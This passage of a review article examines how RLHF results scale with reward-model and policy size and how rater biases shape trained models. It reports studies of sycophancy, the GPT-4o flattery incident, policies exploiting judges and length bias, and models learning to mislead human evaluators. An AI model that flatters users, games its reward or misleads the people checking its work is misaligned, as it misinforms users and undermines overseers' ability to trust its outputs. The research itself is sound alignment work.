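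The gain that Shen and colleagues measured did not shrink between 25 and 150 billion parameters. This is compatible with the finding of Hou and colleagues, who compared RLHF with the SFT model rather than with another RLHF recipe. A better recipe could be equally useful at both sizes even if RLHF as a whole adds less to larger models.

When Shen and colleagues raised the share of new prompts from 10% to 20% or 50%, performance fell noticeably. They conclude that good prompts are scarce. However, raising the share also changed the quality of the prompts, because the method takes the lowest-scoring ones first. A larger share includes higher-scoring prompts, for which bad answers are most likely to be rewarded. The result is strong evidence against adding prompts indiscriminately, but it doesn't show what would happen with five times as many prompts of the same quality.

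### How long training keeps helping

In the ByteDance experiments, the useful length of a run depended on the source of the reward. Tasks checked by a program improved throughout training. Scores rose until about step 2,800 when the generative reward model had a correct answer to compare with. Improvement ended at about step 2,100 when it had only a chosen answer from the SFT model, or when an ordinary reward model gave the score. A single run on mixed prompts can therefore be too short for coding and too long for creative writing. Training on code and mathematics first lets those tasks use more of the run before overoptimisation begins on the others.

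Shen and colleagues also found that the policy's answers became less varied during training. Sampling several answers and ranking them with the reward model is less useful when the answers are nearly the same. Repeated rounds of RLHF do not restore this variety. By the end of training, RLHF did only about as well as drawing five answers from the SFT model and keeping the one that the reward model ranked highest.

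NVIDIA had trouble keeping runs going at all when the reward model was small. In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, Wang and colleagues got their best result after 350 steps, and then training collapsed. They extended the useful run in two stages. First, they averaged the loss within each answer before averaging over the batch, so that long answers no longer counted for more than short ones. This moved the best result to step 550. They then limited extreme rewards with the formula

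shaped reward = tanh[(r − group mean) / group standard deviation]

An answer that scored one standard deviation above its group's average now received a reward of 0.76, and an answer two standard deviations above received 0.96, so an unusually high score brought little extra reward. The best result then came at step 950.

The longer run was not clearly better. Between steps 550 and 950, the Arena-Hard score rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but the score adjusted for length and formatting fell from 46.6 to 45.8. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of these measures, and adding them made little difference. A larger reward model can therefore be worth using partly because it avoids failed runs, a benefit that a comparison of final scores leaves out.

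Letting a policy move further from its starting point can also help. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tried five values of β in DPO on creative writing. The peak rating from a separate judge rose from 357 with the tightest constraint (β = 0.1) to 1,122 with the loosest (β = 0.002), although not every reduction in β brought an improvement. The policy's own reward model also rated it higher, so within this range loosening the constraint led to gains on both measures. The best β may be lower still, and would presumably differ with a weaker reward model.

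### Reward models larger than the policy

The NVIDIA team ran the best-controlled test of reward-model size. They trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters from the same family and on the same data, then used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench rose with size, from 92.0% to 95.2%. The policy trained with the largest reward model had the best style-adjusted Arena-Hard score.

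This adjustment lowered scores much more for the policy trained with the smallest reward model than for the one trained with the largest. The policy trained with the smallest had raised its reward during training by writing longer answers, whereas answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter reward model. The policy trained with the largest reward model also scored about 3% higher on AIME 2025 than the one trained with the smallest, but the choice of reward model changed programming scores by less than 1%. As in other studies, RewardBench was of little use for choosing among good reward models, though Wang and colleagues found it useful for rejecting bad ones.

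The comparison used only one policy, which NVIDIA had already trained on mathematics and code, but the same trend appears in very small models. Wolf and colleagues found that reward models with 160 million parameters consistently produced better policies than ones with 70 million across repeated rounds of RLHF. The advantage was greatest when they combined several reward models, so combining weak reward models was a poor substitute for making each one larger.

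How a reward model is trained can matter more than its size. All four policies that Dou and colleagues tried did better with the 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR model than with the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, averaged 52.7 on the benchmarks with POLAR and 49.6 with WorldPM. Imitating POLAR's reference answers cannot explain the gains, because SFT on the same answers slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy's average.

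*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports an experiment in which a reward model that ranked every pair correctly produced a worse policy than less accurate reward models did. The accurate model gave the policy's answers almost the same score, while the others gave scores that were further apart. Early in training, one imperfect reward model even worked better than the true reward.

### Judges that explain their verdicts

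Generative reward models can also use more computation by writing out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tested whether this trains better policies for writing stories. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one. This judge agreed with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs, and they used its verdicts as the gold standard. They then trained smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict those verdicts. Half of the smaller judges gave only a verdict, and the other half reasoned first.

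Each smaller judge supplied comparisons for training a policy with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The policy wrote two new stories for every prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders to reduce any bias towards the story shown first. DPO then trained the policy on these comparisons. Training took about 460 steps and used some 88,000 prompts.

The researchers rated the policies on the Elo scale, which chess also uses. If policy A's rating is D points above policy B's, then

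P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 means winning 76%.

Among judges that gave only a verdict, larger ones produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. With judges that reasoned, the policy did slightly better with the 8-billion-parameter judge (1,507) than with the 14-billion-parameter one (1,451).

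The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on the test of human-written stories. Yet policies trained with verdict-only judges reached higher peak scores in seven of the eight matched settings. Their average lead across all eight was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Greater accuracy didn't lead to a better policy between two versions of the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge either. The version trained for 250 steps was 79.2% accurate and produced a better policy than the later version, which was 82.3% accurate.

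Larger policies also peaked earlier in training. Under the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of the run, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one at about step 130. The largest policy reached the highest peak, but training it for the usual number of steps would have lost part of the benefit. Gao and colleagues had found that two sizes of policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Both results could hold if larger policies move further from their starting point with each step.

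This result doesn't establish that reasoning makes judges worse, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training. Those that gave only a verdict learned by imitation, while those that reasoned learned by reinforcement learning. The gold judge also gave only a verdict, so its preferences may have been closer to those of the verdict-only judges. When a different and much larger judge compared the two kinds of policy on 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained with verdict-only judges won 42 times, which is too close to half to show which kind was better. A policy could also get a high rating without writing varied stories. In one setting, 94% of the best-rated policy's stories began with the same line.

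Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found almost the opposite. Their gold judge was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it scores an answer. They used it to train judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on general prompts. Among judges that did not reason, larger ones delayed overoptimisation and raised the peak gold score, but the score eventually fell at every size. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising for up to 1,200 steps. Inspection showed that these policies had scored well largely by misleading the judges, so the rising gold score is not evidence of better answers.

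The two studies may disagree because their judges learned to reason differently. Liu and colleagues first trained their judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When they skipped this stage and used reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev, Lile and Rafailov had done, the reasoning judges failed in the same way as those that did not reason. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov could not have included the imitation stage because their gold judge did not write out any reasoning.

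The experiment also showed that judges with nearly equal accuracy can produce policies that perform differently. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, a 4-billion-parameter judge trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning scored 85.9, and an 8-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 86.0. Policies trained with the smaller judge kept improving by the gold judge's standard, while those trained with the larger one overoptimised.

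Using a reasoning model as the judge takes a lot of compute because it has to write an explanation for every answer the policy produces. The most effective judges wrote about 980 tokens per verdict, and judges that wrote about 40 or 200 did worse. Liu and colleagues used half their machines to run the judges and half to train the policies, for a run of about 120 hours.

### Why the results seem to disagree

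The table compares the six main studies. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Study | Policies | Reward models | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 9 to 200 | 9 to 200 | Gain over SFT, mainly in reasoning | Larger policies gained less; a larger reward model helped reasoning but not chat |
| Shen and colleagues | 25 and 150 | Generative reward model and programs that check answers | Gain over an earlier RLHF recipe | Selected prompts helped at both sizes; adding prompts without selection did not |
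| Wang and colleagues | 7 | 7 to 72 | Arena-Hard, mathematics and code | The largest reward model did best on Arena-Hard with style control |
| Dou and colleagues | 7 to 32 | 1.8 to 72 | Average of 20 benchmarks | The larger Qwen policy usually gained fewer points but finished higher |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | 0.6 to 8 | 0.6 to 14, generative | Elo rating from a 32-billion-parameter judge | Larger judges and policies usually did better |
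| Liu and colleagues | 4 to 8 | 1.7 to 14, generative | Score from gpt-oss-120b | Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but did not prevent it |

Much of the disagreement about policy size comes from comparing final performance with gains from training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov fitted a formula to their ratings in which doubling the policy's size added 176 points when the judge gave only a verdict. That figure includes any lead the larger models had before training, whereas Hou and colleagues subtracted the starting score. Both findings can hold for the same models. Under the 27-billion-parameter reward model in Dou and colleagues' experiment, the larger Qwen policy gained less but finished at 66.6, compared with 57.8 for the smaller one. Developers need the final score to choose which model to release, but the gain to decide how much to spend on RLHF.

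How large a gain looks also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose one policy raises its win rate against a fixed opponent from 50% to 75%, and a stronger one raises its rate from 90% to 96.4%. The first has gained 25 percentage points and the second 6.4, but both have gained 191 Elo points, because each has tripled its odds of winning. The same improvement adds fewer points to a benchmark score near the top of the scale, where larger models are more likely to be. Elo ratings have no upper limit, so they make continued improvement easier to see.

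Most of these experiments also kept the reward model fixed while the policy grew. Hou and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter reward model was more than three times the size of their smallest policy but less than a sixth the size of their largest. A policy larger than its reward model may learn less from it and exploit its errors sooner, as the early peak under the reasoning judge suggests. But the size mismatch cannot fully explain why larger policies gained less, since Hou and colleagues found the same pattern with the 200-billion-parameter reward model.

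In the formula for the Elo ratings, doubling the judge's size added 136 points and doubling the policy's added 176, which suggests that developers should enlarge both. However, the fit covers only 16 combinations, and the best division of parameters depended on the type of judge. An 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge did better than the reverse when judges gave only a verdict, but worse with reasoning judges. The formula also leaves out the compute needed to run each model, which is much higher for a judge that writes an explanation.

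The measured benefit of RLHF depends as much on what a test covers as on how it is scored. In a single RLHF stage, NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter model rose from 76.9 to 93.1 on Arena-Hard and from 84.9 to 85.2 on MMLU, but fell from 69.8 to 56.2 on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow exact instructions. Similarly, Anthropic's early finding that RLHF made small models less able but helped large ones concerned skills that the raters were not judging.

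The findings are most consistent for longer training. As training against a fixed, learned reward model continued, improvement usually slowed or reversed while the reward kept rising. Larger reward models postponed this. The slowdown fits the theory in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, in which the number of comparisons limits improvement.

Only one of the six studies, by Shen and colleagues, had people evaluate the trained policies, and it compared two recipes at one model size. The studies therefore don't show how much human raters' preference for an RLHF model over its own SFT version changes between 9 and 200 billion parameters, even though the method was originally meant to satisfy human raters.

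## What human raters reward by mistake

Raters sometimes prefer the worse answer because it agrees with the user, sounds confident or looks thorough. A larger reward model or more comparisons will help predict what raters prefer, but even a perfect reward model would reproduce these mistakes, and a policy trained to score well on it would learn to exploit them.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

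Suppose a user states a false belief, and before RLHF the policy endorses it in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Raters comparing the two prefer the endorsement 52.5% of the time, a bias too small to notice by reading the data. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this means the endorsement's reward is 0.1 higher. With a KL penalty of size β, the best policy multiplies the odds of an endorsement by e^(0.1/β).

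| β | Odds multiplied by | Answers that endorse the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | – | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 97% |

The last row uses InstructGPT's β. Real training stops well short of the best policy, so actual models change less than in the table. But a better optimisation algorithm brings the policy closer to the table's figures, which makes the bias worse.

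Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version. Let p be the probability that the starting policy endorses the belief, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(r/β) over endorsing and correcting answers. The best policy changes the probability of an endorsement by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀]

Endorsements therefore become more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting policy almost always corrects the belief, which gives that policy some protection against the increase.

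The average score of each kind of answer does not determine whether training makes that kind more common. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while 1% of endorsing answers score 3 and the rest score −0.5. Endorsing answers score lower on average, and with β at 2, training lowers their share from 20% to 17%. With β at 0.5, training raises their share to 52%, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few high scores. A developer who checked after light training would see endorsing answers becoming less common and might wrongly expect more training to reduce them further.

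A majority vote does not remove a mistake that raters share. If all raters misjudge the same 30% of comparisons, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time, even though the raters agree perfectly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can produce this kind of bias, and that quality checks based on agreement do not remove it.

### Why raters reward agreement

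Sycophancy is the best-studied of these biases. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested models of different sizes at different stages of RLHF. In their prompts, users introduced themselves, revealed a view on politics, philosophy or language research, and asked a multiple-choice question about it. Larger models echoed the user's view more often. Large models already did this before any RLHF, and the training neither increased the behaviour nor removed it.

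That result does not hold for every pretrained model. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the language-research questions on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy. Only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause of sycophancy in human preference comparisons. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

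The researchers then took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons from 2022 and had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They fitted

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where φ is 1 if the feature favours A, −1 if it favours B and 0 if it favours neither, and α is the feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though raters also favoured truthful answers. No feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. That is still a lead of 0.24 points, more than twice the lead in the example above.

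These are correlations in labels that another model supplied, so Sharma and colleagues also ran a direct test. They collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that convincingly endorsed each one with answers that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each endorsement as the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 samples, and strong optimisation would produce similar answers.

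Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n with up to 32 answers made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the policy repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on their work depended more on whether they said they liked it. Raters reward both truth and agreement, so the outcome depends on whether truthful or agreeable answers score higher on the prompts used.

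Shapira and colleagues tested this explanation on public reward models. They took many factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 answers that endorsed the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. On 30–40% of prompts, the reward models scored the endorsing answers higher on average. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

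The simplest remedy Sharma and colleagues tried was to add a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation before the reward model scored it, which helped somewhat. When choosing among 4,096 answers from a policy told to be sycophantic, the ordinary reward model picked one that endorsed the misconception in about 75% of the hardest cases, whereas a perfect judge of truth would have done so in about 25%.

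Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief:

λ = max{0, β log(m₁/m₀)}

In the first example this equals 0.1, the same as the raters' bias, and the trained policy endorses the belief as often as it did before RLHF. The researchers proved that no other correction achieves this with a smaller change to the policy, but they did not train a model with it. Papadatos and Freedman had shown in 2024 that a cruder penalty reduces sycophancy under best-of-n. Both penalties require a program that detects endorsement, and a policy can learn to exploit the detector's errors as it does the reward model's.

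Another possible remedy is to change who does the rating. A rater may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as Anthropic's and Meta's raters did and as Arena's visitors do. If they are right, having someone else judge the answers would reduce sycophancy at little cost.

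### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's thumbs-up button lets any user rate the answers to their own prompts. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

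The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. OpenAI said the primary signal had been keeping sycophancy in check. If so, the problem came from the balance between the two kinds of feedback. The update combined several changes, so the incident cannot show how much the ratings contributed on their own.

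*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI told its testers to look at tone and style but gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off". The company launched it anyway because users had rated it well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups. Those tests relied on the same kind of approval that the model had been trained on, so they were poorly suited to revealing sycophancy.

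Restoring the earlier model fixed the immediate problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with advice users later regret, but not with false beliefs they never discover.

### What users reward

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did.

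| Prompts | Number | People | Models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% more than people |
| Reddit posts whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Descriptions of harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The 49% seems to be in percentage points, since it is the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated. If so, the models affirmed about 87% of users asking for general advice. The zero for the Reddit posts comes from how the researchers selected them, so the 51% is best read as how often the models disagreed with the community.

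Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effect of sycophantic replies. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The researchers did not include a neutral reply, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. The difference between the groups could therefore come from flattery doing harm, criticism doing good, or both.

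Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the replies that had made people less willing to apologise. Raters hired to judge other people's conversations have less reason to enjoy the flattery, but a company that measures success by ratings and return visits still has an incentive to favour flattering replies, whatever data it trains on.

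Cheng and colleagues tested two mild remedies, and neither worked. Making the reply less warm and human did not reduce its effect on people's judgement. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but it influenced them just as much.

### Whether preference-based tuning is to blame

Showing that preference-based tuning causes sycophancy requires changing only the preferences. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then had the user object in one of 11 ways and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. It switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Later training on checkable rewards hardly changed the rate.

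No human had rated the pairs. In about half of them, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model writes better answers. The larger model also gave in to objections 22.5 times as often. When the researchers trained on these pairs alone, the rate of this sycophancy rose to 35%. When they kept the same prompts and answers but swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, it fell to 0.6%.

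Across 15 models trained on pairs from different authors, the log ratio of the two authors' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Six other preference-based methods were at least as prone to the effect as DPO. SFT on the preferred answers produced less than half the increase in sycophancy that DPO did, so the contrast with the rejected answers mattered more than the preferred answers.

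The data contained no visible examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations with more than one turn. A user corrected a fact in just 11 of those, and the model never gave way. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had flagged, with little effect. The increase was less than half as large when they drew answers from many models and had GPT-4.1 choose between them. So replacing human raters with models does not prevent sycophancy, and a developer can introduce it without rewarding any sycophantic answers. But the experiment does not measure how much human raters' preference for agreement contributes.

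Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain why earlier studies disagreed about where the behaviour begins. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, from pretraining to release. For each multiple-choice question they measured how firmly the model held its answer and how far a user's suggestion moved it:

gap = log[P(own answer) / P(suggested answer)]

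push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

A user's suggestion can change a model's answer only if it pushes the model toward the suggested answer by at least the gap in log-probability between the two answers. A model that gives its own answer 80% and the suggested one 10% has a gap of 2.1, so a push of 1.5 doesn't change its answer. The same push changes the answer of a model that gives them 50% and 25%, because the gap is only 0.7. Post-training multiplied the gap by 2 to 20, so tuned models can look more resistant while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

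Measured this way, sycophancy was two behaviours. The first, which Perez and colleagues had tested, was moving towards a claim that appeared in the prompt. Pretrained models already did this, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong. The second, abandoning an answer when the user objects, came mostly from post-training. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models gave up 20% or less of their correct answers in nearly every group of questions. Released models gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. If the objection named a wrong alternative, tuned models adopted it 61–100% of the time.

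Preference-based tuning was not always responsible. In OLMo 2, the rate of giving in to a bare objection rose at every stage after pretraining. In Tülu 3, it was highest after SFT, and DPO then lowered it. Blank and colleagues also found that DPO lowered the rate slightly, but it more than doubled when they retrained Tülu 3 on pairs from the two Qwen models. The effect therefore depends on the data, and developers can choose data that reduces it. Most of the models that Yao and colleagues tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none reasoned before answering, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants.

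Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 70–85% lower than its predecessor on tests for sycophancy and encouragement of delusions, and Google said that Gemini 3 was less sycophantic than earlier versions. Both companies chose their own tests. On *BrokenMath* (2025), an academic benchmark of subtly false theorems for models to prove, the best model still went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on artificial examples, in which a claim's truth did not depend on the user's opinion, reduced sycophancy on new prompts without lowering benchmark scores.

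### Convincing wrong answers

Raters can make mistakes even when users express no opinion. If a rater cannot check an answer in the time available, the policy gets as much reward for an answer that only looks correct as for one that is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks where they knew the right answer and the evaluators did not.

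In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model of similar size wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after PPO.

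The table gives the results for three rewards. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
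| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests evaluators thought of and avoided the obvious mistakes they usually looked for. Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before, spending an average of 558 seconds on each program, up from 540 before training. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people much less.

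There are reasons to doubt these results. A passage averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words, which few people can read in three minutes. Guessing between two answers gives an error rate of 50%, and evaluators did little better than that before training began. The programming reward did not come from a reward model, though it agreed with evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as evaluators agreed with one another.

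In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection. They report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. In the online discussion of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a commenter reports that Wen defends the setup as realistic. One failed replication does not show that the effect is absent, but the percentages in the table are no longer reliable estimates of what ordinary RLHF does.

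Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activations. The method had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, at spotting bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did hardly better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model. Giving raters more time or assistance is the more direct remedy, since their mistakes come from what they cannot check.

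### Longer answers

Length is a superficial feature that is easy to measure, so researchers can test how much of RLHF's benefit comes from it. Stiennon and colleagues found that it explained about a quarter of their summariser's advantage. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) studied length in three settings, including general and technical question answering. They compared the rewards of answers of similar length before and after PPO, and found that most of the increase in reward came from writing longer answers.

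They then removed the reward model and rewarded length alone. As judged by a language model, this achieved most of the improvement over the SFT model that ordinary RLHF had. The result casts doubt on the judge as well as the reward model, since a judge that favours long answers will rate a policy trained to write them highly. Wen and colleagues describe the outcome in the setting that used StackExchange votes as long answers of reduced quality.

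Singhal and colleagues limited the growth in answer length by changing the comparisons and the reinforcement learning, but no change worked equally well in every setting. They traced most of the problem to the reward models, which had learned the bias toward length from the comparisons. NVIDIA's largest reward model later kept answer length much more stable than its smallest one did, but a larger reward model will still learn to favour length if raters like it for its own sake.

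### More similar answers

Raters see two answers at a time, so they cannot notice that a model gives everyone the same joke. The comparisons don't penalise repetition across conversations, and optimisation encourages it. Suppose the starting policy uses two styles equally often and raters prefer one of them 55% of the time. The best policy uses the preferred style 55% of the time with β at 1, and 98% of the time with β at 0.05.

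Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT, best-of-n and PPO on the same pretrained models, in summarisation and instruction following. When they sampled several answers to each prompt, the answers varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT. Answers to different prompts also became somewhat more alike, which suggests that the policy was settling into a single style. But RLHF generalised better than SFT to prompts unlike those in its training data.

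When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty, which ought to restore variety, performance fell as expected, but the variety of answers to the same prompt also fell. Less variety matters a good deal for creative writing, but it may do no harm for a factual question with one right answer.

### Problems that more data cannot fix

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates problems that developers can solve within RLHF from fundamental ones that require a different approach. For the problems below, the distinction is nearly the same as whether more comparisons would help.

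| Problem | Would more comparisons help? |
|---|---|
| Raters make careless mistakes | Yes, if several people judge the same pair |
| Raters are unlike the people who use the model | Yes, if the new raters come from the missing groups |
| A few raters give deliberately bad labels | Partly, because honest labels dilute them |
| The reward model misjudges unfamiliar answers | Yes, if the new comparisons include such answers |
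| Raters cannot judge difficult tasks | No |
| Policies can learn to mislead raters | No, and more optimisation may make it worse |
| A choice between two answers reveals little about the reasons for it | Only slowly; written corrections carry more information but cost more |
| People want different things | No |

Sycophancy belongs partly in each half of the table, because better-informed raters would make fewer factual mistakes, but a rater who knows the truth may still prefer a tactful answer to a blunt one.

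The last problem differs from the others because nobody has made a mistake. Suppose 60% of people want a direct verdict on a moral question and 40% want the arguments on each side. The reward model then scores the verdict 0.41 points higher. If the starting policy gives both kinds of answer equally often, the best policy with β at 0.05 gives the verdict more than 99.9% of the time. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would estimate the 60% more precisely but would not help the minority. The Bradley-Terry formula treats such disagreement the same way as carelessness, so a developer cannot tell from the fitted scores whether to correct it or respect it.

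One response is to give each user a model that fits their own preferences. This makes sycophancy harder to remedy, because a system that learns what a person likes to hear can also learn which false beliefs they hold. Researchers at MIT reported in 2026 that adapting an assistant to its user over repeated sessions can make it more flattering.

Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tried another approach in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Find Agreement Among Humans with Diverse Preferences*. They collected people's written opinions on contested political and moral questions and had a 70-billion-parameter model draft statements that a whole group might accept. Their reward model predicted how much each member would agree with a draft, and a separate rule combined the predictions. The developer could therefore decide openly whether to favour the average member or the least satisfied one,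 whereas training an ordinary reward model settles this without anyone noticing. Participants preferred the resulting statements to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to reject the statement.

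## Helping or replacing the human rater

Raters can check a summary of a Reddit post against the post. They have to read a whole novel to check a summary of it, and they may need hours and expert knowledge to check a large program. Collecting more comparisons does not help if raters cannot tell which answer is better. Researchers have therefore tried to make the rater's job easier or to give it to a model or a program.

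| Approach | What people supply | What the reward comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the task | Comparisons of short pieces | A reward model trained on those comparisons |
| Helping the rater | Verdicts reached with a model's critique to hand | A reward model trained on better-informed comparisons |
| AI feedback | Written principles or instructions | A model's choices between answers |
| More computation per verdict | Comparisons for training the judge | Several written verdicts combined |
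| Checkable rewards | Problems with known answers or tests | A program |

### Summarising a book in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split up the task of summarising novels that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised them. The model then summarised batches of these summaries, repeating the process until only one summary was left. Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. At a factor of eight, three steps reduce a 100,000-word novel to about 195 words.

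Raters compared two summaries of the same passage, or of the same batch of summaries, and considered only the text they were shown. The rest of the training followed OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study. The researchers estimated that each comparison of whole-book summaries would have cost over 50 times as much, because raters would have had to read the book.

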